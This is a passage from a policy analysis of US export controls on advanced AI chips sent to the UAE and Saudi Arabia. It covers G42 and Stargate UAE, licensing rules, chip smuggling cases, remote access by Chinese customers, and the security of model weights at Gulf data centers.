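If a company breaks the conditions of its licence, BIS can revoke the licence and cut the company off from American technology. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, or about $2 billion on a $1 billion order. But American officials can't simply collect chips that are already in Abu Dhabi, so their main leverage is that the owner will also want the next generation of chips.

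Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that a company headquartered in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it takes delivery. A Chinese company's Dubai subsidiary therefore can't buy them without a licence. Renting is different, because a customer who rents computing time never receives a chip. In the Gulf, the US government has controlled renting mainly through conditions in the chip owner's licence.

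### From a near-ban to the Diffusion Rule

In late 2023 the Biden administration extended its chip controls to much of the Middle East. This effectively barred Nvidia's flagship chips from Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to ECFR's *Trump’s AI thaw*. Both countries had close technology ties with Chinese companies, and American officials feared the chips would end up in China. Sellers could still apply for licences, but the change halted or delayed several large Gulf projects.

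Microsoft offered a way around the impasse in April 2024, when it invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. In return, G42 removed equipment made by China's Huawei and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, and said a binding agreement with both governments backed the deal. In effect, an American company with a great deal to lose was vouching for an Emirati one, though Microsoft also had a commercial interest in G42's approval.

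The Biden administration then tried to replace case-by-case bargaining with a worldwide system. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Trump returned to office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with generous exceptions for 18 close allies. China and other embargoed countries could get almost no chips. Most other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, faced caps.

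An ordinary country in this middle group could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s between 2025 and 2027. Companies that met strict security standards could exceed this cap, but an American cloud company could place no more than 7 percent of its AI computing in any one middle-group country. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE will have about five times the computing that the ordinary national cap allowed.

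On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* described the change as the administration's gamble that competing with Chinese suppliers in the Gulf and beyond would bring American companies enough revenue and innovation to outweigh a greater risk of chips reaching adversaries.

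BIS promised a replacement, but its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on July 14, 2026 that the administration no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The worldwide licence requirement remains in the regulations, but BIS has chosen to enforce it only for certain countries and buyers. A later administration could probably extend enforcement without writing a new rule.

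### The May 2025 agreements

Trump toured the Gulf in the same week and announced the UAE agreement that is the basis for the Abu Dhabi campus. The best-known number attached to the agreement came from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, not from either government. According to that report, which Fortune carried as *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year through 2027, though the two sides were still negotiating. Bajwa of Reuters relayed that a fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the UAE.

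The table separates the terms that governments have published from those known only through the press.

| Term | Published or only reported? |
|---|---|
| 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE | Reported (Fortune) |
| One fifth for G42, four fifths for American companies | Reported (Bajwa) |
| Emirati backing for US data centers as large and powerful as those in the UAE | Published by the White House |
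| Emirati rules brought closer to American ones, with protection against diversion | Published in outline |
| G42's removal of Chinese equipment | Stated publicly by companies and officials |
| 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, approved in November 2025 | Published |
| Security and reporting conditions on those chips | Existence published, details not |

At 2 kilowatts per chip, 500,000 chips need 1 GW. Importing that many each year, the reported ceiling, would let the UAE fill its 5 GW campus in five years. G42's share of 100,000 chips a year would fill only 200 MW annually, the size of Stargate UAE's first phase.

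This split doesn't fit easily with what is known about Stargate UAE. If G42 owns the chips there, as seems likely, the full gigawatt would use up five years of its reported share. Fortune also reported that G42 could eventually buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, which is half to three quarters of what the finished cluster is due to hold. Either some of the chips will belong to OpenAI or Oracle, or the final terms were looser than the reported ones.

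Even so, G42 alone stood to receive far more computing than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*.

#### Matching investment in the United States

The White House said that the UAE would "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. Read strictly, this promise would require about $220 billion, the cost of 5 GW at Epoch AI's typical price. But an Emirati fund with a small stake in a 5 GW American project could claim to have helped finance all 5 GW, and the project might have gone ahead without its money.

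The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Its trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said in July 2026 that the country was ahead of schedule, TNW reports. The pledge covers the whole American economy, so we can't tell from that progress whether the UAE is matching its own data centers with investment in American ones.

#### Ties with China

Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, G42 had cut its ties with China. The commitment is hard for outsiders to assess without a published text that defines which ties are forbidden. For example, an operator could remove every Huawei server and still have Chinese customers.

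*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, argued that the Gulf partnerships could become a model for American AI deals elsewhere. It warned that without effective governance and continued US leverage, the partnerships might use American technology but work against American interests.

### Chips approved and chips delivered

The agreement did not include the export licences. The first took months to be issued, and American companies got them first. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) says that the administration reportedly left G42 out of an initial round of approvals, and that in October 2025 the company was still insisting it had the safeguards to house and own the most advanced chips.

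The U.S. Department of Commerce approved Nvidia chip sales to G42 and Humain on November 19, 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*), while the Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. In a story carried by the radio station KFGO, Reuters estimated that 35,000 such chips were worth $1 billion.

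G42 (2025) welcomed the approval as a "pivotal transition from planning to deployment", but 35,000 chips need only about 70 MW, roughly a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW. They are also only 7 percent of the UAE's reported yearly ceiling. Humain would need some 3 million chips to fill its planned 6 GW, so its approval covered a little more than 1 percent of them.

The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that the department did not specify. Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which strongly favors Gulf exports as a way to outbuild China, recommended publicizing the requirements as part of a clear roadmap. Operators would then know what to build, and outsiders could judge whether the conditions were demanding. BIS could publish the main obligations while keeping secret any details that would help an attacker.

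Deliveries lagged behind export approvals. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first shipments would bring Stargate UAE's initial 200 MW online, but the start of that capacity was still unconfirmed in early December. Humain's first planned batch of 18,000 chips was about half the number it had permission to buy.

In November 2025 Microsoft said its own data centers in the UAE had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and that it had licences to bring in the equivalent of 60,400 more. An H100 does about three times the work of an A100, so these equal roughly 7,000 and 19,000 H100s. Together they amount to about a tenth of the computing planned for Stargate UAE's first phase.

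### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department largely replaced this system for the UAE. In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the department credited the country with a "key role" in supporting the American campaign in the war with Iran, which had begun in February. Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs G42, had approached the White House directly after the war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW.

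BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries that includes NATO members and other close partners. The UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral agreements governments use to coordinate export controls, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

The new status doesn't open chip sales to every Emirati company. Instead, BIS published a list of organizations that can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

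- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

The company receiving the chips and all their users must be on the list. G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all on it, so Nvidia can now supply Stargate UAE without an application. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips.

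Companies outside the list can ask to join it. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule doesn't require consulting the Defense or Energy Departments, which help review ordinary licences. BIS also promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also leads. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system ends debate inside the administration over chips for companies like G42.

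#### How much did the rule loosen?

Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises exporters, stresses that the rule "does not generally ease" chip exports to the UAE, because everyone not on its list still needs a licence. That is correct, but the remaining licence requirement matters little for AI because the listed companies are building the large campuses.

The harshest assessment comes from Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. They argue that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on its earlier shipments. Those conditions, which included limits on Chinese customers' remote access, ended with the licences. They add that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. Two of the three also wrote the Carnegie study that ranked the UAE first for data center value in peacetime, so they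 do recognise the country's strengths.

Approval under the new rule doesn't override the separate bans on certain users and uses, so G42 still can't pass its chips to a Chinese company or knowingly help one evade the rules. The bigger loss is that American officials can see and demand less while the chips are running.

Helberg told Congress in February that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials check who was using its clusters. He called it unprecedented. After a meeting in March, however, the State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The same statement linked the UAE's continued access to chips with "demonstrable security compliance". In July, Core42's chief executive,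 Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the new rule inaccurate and said the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

#### The April 2027 deadline

If G42 and Core42 don't "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they must apply to keep their approval. BIS did not define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, and in September 2026 Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. Another option was to establish a new company in the United States. A change of ownership alone might not be enough, because the text of the rule ends both approvals on April 6, 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice.

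The deadline gives the administration leverage over G42 that the rest of the rule mostly doesn't provide. It also falls before most of Stargate UAE's chips are likely to arrive. If G42's approval lapsed, OpenAI or Oracle might buy those chips instead, since their approvals have no end date. G42 would then be more like a landlord for their chips. The rule doesn't require G42 to give up chips it has already received.

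#### Saudi Arabia and the November rule

Humain has no such list to join, and it and the American companies that want to install chips in Saudi Arabia still need licences. A 500 MW data center for xAI would require about 250,000 chips, seven times the number approved for Humain in 2025. Leber and colleagues expect Saudi Arabia to ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to serve as the template.

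While loosening controls on the UAE, the administration has tightened them elsewhere. On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a 132-page rule aimed at Chinese and other restricted companies that train models in data centers they don't own. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the commerce secretary considers unusually likely routes for diversion. The new licence requirement does not cover Saudi Arabia or the UAE.

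The November rule also requires data centers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. If BIS applies this duty worldwide, it could restore some of the checks on remote access that the UAE's licences used to contain. But Johnson describes the new data center restrictions as covering countries under arms embargoes, so their effect on G42 is uncertain.

### Do the rules cover model weights?

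An American AI company that serves users from Abu Dhabi sends its model weights there as well as chips, and the Diffusion Rule would have regulated both. It would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. BIS dropped this control along with the rest of the rule in May 2025.

The July 2026 rule lists chips, servers, and related software and technology. Model weights are not on that list, so permission to receive chips in the UAE is separate from permission to run a particular model there. A chip licence could still protect weights indirectly, by requiring the operator to guard the servers that hold them. Licences can no longer impose that requirement on the listed companies, which is why Leber and colleagues expect theft of weights to become harder to prevent.

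The Commerce Department has since shown that it can restrict a model without a standing rule on weights. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that such interventions amount to a licensing system in practice.

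The action lasted 19 days and applied to one company, so it didn't settle when a developer may keep model weights in a foreign data center. But it adds a risk for the Gulf campuses. A customer could have approved chips, power and a finished building in Abu Dhabi, and the department could still object to the newest model. The campus could run older models in the meantime, but a tenant that leased it for frontier work would be paying for capacity it couldn't use as planned.

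### The investment in Trump's crypto company

Critics of the UAE agreement also question why the administration made it. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, shortly before Trump returned to office in January 2025. The chip agreement followed in May. The public learned of the purchase only a year after it happened, when the Wall Street Journal reported a price of $500 million.

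MGX also used World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, for its $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). A stablecoin is a crypto token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer invests the dollars that buyers pay for the tokens and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the holder kept the tokens.

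Democrats raised the 49 percent stake at the February hearing. After the July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren said the government was rewarding the man behind the purchase with unrestricted chips for G42 and favorable treatment for MGX. She called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

Helberg answered that the accusation wrongly assumes the UAE got something it could not otherwise have had, since the administration wants to export American AI anyway. World Liberty has denied any connection between the investment and chip policy. TNW set out the sequence of events without claiming a link, and noted that no one had made a finding of improper conduct.

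The record partly fits Helberg's explanation. Humain received the same number of chips as G42 on the same day, though Humain's owner had no known stake in World Liberty, and the administration has promoted AI exports to many countries. The July rule is harder to explain this way, because it gave the UAE a privilege that Saudi Arabia and Israel did not get. The UAE's role in the war is another possible reason, but it doesn't obviously explain the sentence about MGX.

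The president has a conflict of interest because his family has received hundreds of millions of dollars from a foreign official's company, and he oversees the department that decides what that official may buy. The conflict exists even if the money didn't secure the chips, and the timing can't prove that it did. It also makes the agreement more fragile, because a future administration that suspected a corrupt bargain would have a reason to reopen the approvals and could do so without Congress.

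### Bills in Congress

Members of the Congress that ends on January 3, 2027 have proposed several changes to the export system. Most target China, but some would affect the Gulf campuses directly.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved. These requirements would be a modest burden for an honest operator in Abu Dhabi and would give American officials a check that no longer depended on licence conditions.

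The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department require a licence when a foreign user reaches controlled chips over the internet. The department could then act against a Chinese company that rents computing from G42, even though G42 needs no licence for its chips.

Another proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate added it to the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators removed it in December. Priority access to chips would help American buyers less if they lack power rather than chips.

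The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries. It would also let trusted American companies ship chips to allied and neutral countries without individual licences if they met security standards. That could help an American cloud company open a data center in Saudi Arabia, but it would do less for Humain, which would still need a licence to own the chips itself.

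## Chip smuggling, stolen models and Chinese access

China could benefit from a Gulf AI campus without owning any of it. Smugglers could divert chips meant for the site, a Chinese company could rent the site's chips remotely, and spies could copy the models that run there. Each risk needs its own defense, because guards who can stop a truck loaded with servers won't notice a customer logging in from Shenzhen or an engineer copying a file.

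### Smuggled chips

A smuggled chip lets a Chinese developer train and run models for years without oversight. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, with illegally selling servers containing Nvidia B300 chips to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The alleged scheme involved 130 servers, of which 74 entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). At eight chips per server, those 74 servers would contain about 600 chips, compared with the roughly 100,000 that Stargate UAE's first 200 MW has room for.

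Those chips come in liquid-cooled racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne each. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that nobody could sneak such racks out of a building and that an inspector could simply visit and count them. His argument is good for chips already running in a hall that OpenAI pays to use, because OpenAI would notice if part of its computing disappeared.

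The argument is weaker for chips in transit. In the known smuggling cases, the equipment usually vanished before a legitimate data center used it. EconoTimes reviewed five American prosecutions with 14 defendants and found front companies and transit points in Southeast Asia. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a Florida case in which the buyer was a real estate company that had never completed a deal, and all four people arrested lived in the United States. Another group allegedly planned to ship chips through Thailand, according to the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Federal authorities arrested a California business owner accused of helping smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers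 To China*.

None of these accounts involves a Gulf campus. That is only weak evidence of good security there, because few advanced chips had reached the Gulf and prosecutors can only charge smuggling they have discovered.

#### Abu Dhabi compared with Texas

Buying chips under false pretenses may be easier in Texas than in Abu Dhabi. A sale within the United States needs no export licence, while only a short list of organizations in the UAE can receive advanced chips without one. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies that obtained Nvidia chips inside the United States. Some then leased or sold the chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

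Once chips go missing, though, they are easier to pursue in Texas, because federal agents can get a warrant to search a warehouse in Houston but need Emirati cooperation in Abu Dhabi. The UAE is also a major shipping hub, so smugglers have more ways to move goods onward. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register acknowledges this problem and notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an export control officer in the country to work on it with local authorities.

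#### What inspectors can check

People who doubt the inspections can cite a March 2026 case, described in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. One defendant, Wally Liaw, co-founded the American server maker Super Micro. The company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the inspectors saw nonworking dummies. At eight chips each, that many servers would hold about 17,000 chips, nearly half the number that Washington approved for G42 in 2025. One defendant pleaded guilty in November 2026, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and a third man remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

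If the allegations are true, counting boxes isn't enough. A better inventory check would confirm each chip's identity electronically and run a computation on the chip. It would cover warehouses and repair centers as well as data halls.

Location verification can then check where a chip is between visits. A trusted server in the UAE sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 500 km. The nearest part of China is more than 2,300 km from Abu Dhabi, so a reply from there would take at least 23 milliseconds. The test can't show who is using the chip.

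These checks have to continue as the chips age. If owners replace them every four years, Stargate UAE's first phase will eventually have 100,000 used chips to sell, store or destroy. Chinese buyers who can't get newer chips might still pay well for used ones.

### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company that rents chips in Abu Dhabi can send its data and software there over the internet, train a model, and download the weights without smuggling any chips. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote RAND's forecast of AI power demand, told Transformer in 2024 that Gulf operators could give China cloud access or even train models themselves and send them to China.

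A customer with just 1 percent of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW could repeat the training run for DeepSeek's V3, a late-2024 model, in around 46 days. That share will be equivalent to about 2,500 H100s. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and the run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Matching the best models of 2026 would take a much larger share, giving the operator more chances to notice.

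The main defense is customer screening. Before renting out chips, the operator checks which company is paying, who owns it, and what it wants to do. While the chips run, the operator can also check whether the activity fits that purpose. A large training job is fairly easy to notice because it keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks. G42 told Semafor that it tracks activity in its data centers in real time and can spot computing patterns that suggest a customer is building a very large model.

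In February 2026 G42 announced that it also plans to verify the location of its American chips, record their authorized uses, and track computing through cryptographic records that are hard to forge. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state, told Congress that this could become a model for other companies on "a voluntary basis" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). G42's secure environment for American chips was running by March, according to a State Department statement quoted by Bloomberg Government.

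Voluntary screening costs money. A G42 executive complained that compliance had made the company's prices too high and that it was losing customers to less strict competitors, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The executive wanted Washington to impose the same requirements on everyone. At the time, G42's chip licences required the safeguards. G42 can now buy chips without those conditions, so it has more freedom to relax the safeguards, though it still has to satisfy Washington before its current approval runs out in April 2027.

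Strong encryption can also make screening harder. Core42, G42's cloud company, offers a service on which foreign governments can't read customers' data, even if a court orders the cloud provider to hand it over. Emirati hospitals and ministries have good reasons to want this. But it also keeps American officials from reading the data, so they have to judge customers by their identity, payments and computing use.

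#### Which customers are the risk?

A building used only by OpenAI is fairly easy to supervise because there are no spare chips to rent out. OpenAI still has to screen the people who use its models, as it does in Texas. The risk is greater for G42's own share of the chips and for the other 4 GW of the campus, whose tenants are mostly unknown.

Chinese companies can also rent computing from American data centers, but US officials can subpoena a Texas operator's customer records. With an Emirati operator on the licence-free list, they have to rely on American tenants, voluntary monitoring or help from the UAE. Saudi Arabia's Humain still needs licences, so Washington can write limits on Chinese users into them.

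### G42's ties to China

Customer screening depends on the operator wanting to turn Chinese customers away, so G42's history matters. The company once used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up his American citizenship to become an Emirati citizen. In November 2023, the New York Times reported on American intelligence concerns about G42. An executive later said the company complied with all regulations and was working with Microsoft to replace its Chinese hardware, according to Fortune (2023).

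G42 told CSIS's researchers that it had then sold its stakes in ByteDance, Honor and the server maker xFusion, and had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware. Much of that equipment had already lost a lot of its value. Microsoft officials partly confirmed this account, saying their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment and throw it away. White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called Microsoft's investment a "positive development" because it pushed Huawei out, according to Fortune (2024).

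G42's sale of its Chinese investments is less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs G42, also oversees Lunate, so control of the shares may hardly have changed. CSIS also notes that Lunate offers an index fund that holds Alibaba and Xiaomi shares, but this is weaker evidence because an index fund buys whatever companies are in its index.

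Other Emirati companies kept their Chinese partners. In February 2024 the state telecom company e&, which then owned 40 percent of Khazna, the developer of Stargate UAE, agreed to work with Huawei on more efficient networks and data centers. Emirati officials told CSIS that they would separate from China in AI but not in trade generally. This policy is believable because China is the UAE's largest trading partner, but it means Chinese companies will keep doing business with the campus's owners. CSIS also cites Saudi joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and a Saudi investment in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

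#### The alleged missile technology transfer

The most serious allegation against G42 is that its technology reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. US intelligence agencies learned of this in 2022, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by Middle East Eye. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran and China, identifies the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17.

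The allegation rests on unnamed sources, and the intelligence behind it isn't public. It also predates G42's break with its Chinese suppliers. But if true, it involves the same company, chairman and Chinese recipient that worry Washington now. It would show that a transfer of knowledge can matter even when every American chip stays where it should.

#### The CIA officer who vetted G42

In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *The CIA Operative Who Spied on the U.A.E* reported that the CIA had sent Jonny Gannon, an officer with more than two decades of experience, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess whether G42 and Sheikh Tahnoun could be trusted. Gannon worked under diplomatic cover at the embassy and examined G42's leaders, Chinese partners and security practices, according to The Jerusalem Post.

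Gannon also acted as a go-between, hinting to Emirati officials about possible problems American intelligence had found with G42's Chinese links so that they could respond, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and strengthened its compliance, and Sheikh Tahnoun agreed to outside checks. Some officials in Washington thought this approach drew the UAE away from China, while others still didn't trust the country with the technology.

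The report supports G42's claim that it fixed problems when Americans raised them. But an officer who helps a company pass a test can no longer judge it entirely independently. By responding to hints, G42 also showed only that it would fix problems Americans had already found. Gannon has since left the CIA and helps connect American companies with Emirati officials, which is another reason to want someone else's assessment.

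### Stolen model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The thief can run the model privately, remove its safety training, and use it to build a successor. The developer can't cut off the thief's access.

The file containing a model's weights is small by data center standards. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection could send in less than 15 minutes. Developers can improve security by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the same file would take more than nine days to send, so the people monitoring the network would have time to react. Limits like this are practical for chatbots because text answers are small.

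A developer can learn from another company's model without copying its weights by training its own model on the other model's answers, a technique called distillation. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's know-how, possibly through distillation. Keeping the servers in the United States doesn't prevent this, because anyone with access to the service can attempt it from anywhere.

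#### Insiders and intruders

Yusuf Mahmood, then a researcher at RAND, told Transformer in 2024 that developers would find it "significantly harder" to secure model weights abroad. American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and stop theft on foreign territory. A worker at the site can also spend months near the machines, and the host government might help steal the weights or steal them itself.

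The UAE's dependence on foreign workers makes vetting harder. About 15 percent of AI specialists in the UAE studied there, while nearly 70 percent of those in the United States studied in the US, according to an estimate cited by Leber and colleagues. An employer in Abu Dhabi may need to check school, work and police records in a dozen countries. Semafor reports that G42 screens its staff and doesn't let Chinese nationals work in its data centers. That rule doesn't exclude people of other nationalities who might help China for money, so the operator also needs to limit what each worker can access.

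American sites are also vulnerable to insiders. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. Google's location in California did make it easier for American investigators to build a case.

Several safeguards could narrow the gap between Abu Dhabi and Texas:

- **American operators.** If OpenAI or Oracle employees run the servers, G42 can maintain the building without having passwords to the models. The operator checks who enters the halls and who logs in to each machine.
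- **Separate systems.** G42 keeps its servers on different networks from the cameras and cooling equipment, so a fault in a cheap device is less likely to expose a model. It also told Semafor that it uses only hardware from Western countries, to avoid hidden access for China.
- **Hardware encryption.** Recent Nvidia chips can keep a model encrypted in memory. Before OpenAI sends the decryption key, the chip has to prove that it is genuine and is running approved software. OpenAI could keep the key server in the United States and stop issuing keys if it lost confidence in the site.

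Hardware encryption is probably the most useful of these in a foreign data center because the developer doesn't have to trust the building's owner as much. Encryption alone can't make a site safe, since the chip still has to run the model and OpenAI's own employees still have access.

### Can commercial security stop a state?

The best public account of security at a G42 site comes from CSIS. Gregory Allen, Georgia Adamson, Lennart Heim and Sam Winter-Levy visited the UAE in October 2024 and toured a 21 MW data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 and Microsoft told them that the security controls matched ordinary American commercial standards. The researchers found no reason to dispute this but said they couldn't fully verify it. The UAE paid for some members' travel and lodging but didn't fund the research or see the report in advance.

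G42 said it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from a catalog published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They include controls on staff access, record keeping and responses to break-ins. The US government requires about 400 controls from the same catalog for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. G42 may count controls differently from the government, and a list of controls doesn't measure how well a company applies them.

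Companies design commercial security controls mainly to protect customers' privacy and stop criminals, so even a full set has limits against a state. Criminals tend to move to an easier target when an attack becomes difficult, but a state that wants one particular model can't switch. It can spend years on the attempt, recruit an employee, or use an undisclosed software flaw it has saved for such a valuable target. An auditor can confirm that a company reviews its access logs without testing whether the company would detect a foreign intelligence service.

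CSIS cites a RAND analysis that found model weights need much stronger protection than AI companies or cloud providers were giving them in either the United States or the UAE. RAND's 2024 study set out five levels of security, from one that can stop amateurs to one meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thought reaching the highest level would take years and require government help.

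So CSIS's finding reflects well on G42 only by commercial standards. It suggests that this site was about as well protected as a typical American one, at a time when neither was ready to defend against a determined state. The visit also took place two years ago, at a small Microsoft facility. Stargate UAE's first phase is almost ten times as large, with different tenants, so it would need a separate inspection.

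People disagree about Gulf security largely because they concentrate on different risks. Sacks's point about heavy racks is persuasive for installed chips, but CSIS says physical security is only part of the problem, because outsiders can use the chips remotely and models can be stolen over a network. Leber and colleagues doubt that American officials still have the authority to enforce the terms that matter, an objection that counting racks doesn't answer. For a campus with a few large American tenants, remote access and theft of model weights probably deserve more attention than missing hardware.

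### Which work is safe to host?

The danger of model theft depends heavily on what the campus runs. It could hold last year's chatbot or the unfinished successor to OpenAI's best model, and you can't tell which from the number of chips or megawatts.

| Work | What a thief could copy | Value to the thief | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with older models | Weights that competitors may already match | Low and falling | Good commercial security and customer screening |
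| Inference with the newest models | Weights of a leading model | High for a year or more | American operators, hardware encryption and strict limits on outgoing data |
| Training the newest models | Unfinished weights, training software, data and research results | Highest | Security that can withstand a capable state |

Older models lose their value to thieves fairly quickly. Egan cites research showing that the computing needed to match a model halves about every eight months. After two years, a competitor can build an equal model with about an eighth of the computing, so stealing the original saves much less. Hosting such a model in Abu Dhabi is a modest risk, and cheap Gulf power suits the older chips that might run it.

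Whether to host the newest models in the Gulf is harder to decide. OpenAI could serve Gulf users from Texas, since the distance would add only about a fifth of a second to each answer. The case for hosting them locally is stronger when American data centers are full or when customers can't send their data abroad. Emirati law, for example, generally requires companies to keep health data in the country. In those cases, OpenAI could start with models one generation old and add the newest after outside experts have tested the site.

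A G42 executive suggested a similar delay for chips. Under this "N-1" policy, the United States would keep the latest chips to itself for perhaps six months before exporting them. A delay for models would protect better against theft, because a copied model can be used immediately on any suitable chips.

Training is the hardest kind of computing to justify placing abroad. Training servers hold the weights along with the methods that produced them, and the engineers who fix problems during a run need wide access. A thief could also get a model before its developer has finished testing it for dangerous abilities. Egan, who supports building data centers in the Gulf under strict safeguards, wants to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and offer less advanced computing to other partners.

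Her division is sensible, but American companies would have to follow it voluntarily, because the export rules for the UAE cover chips but not model weights. Companies could also make the division less clear without moving a full training run abroad. Developers increasingly improve finished models by having them attempt many tasks and training them on the results, which takes a lot of inference. If OpenAI did that work on its newest model in Abu Dhabi, the site would hold much of what a thief would look for in a training center, even if OpenAI called it an inference campus.

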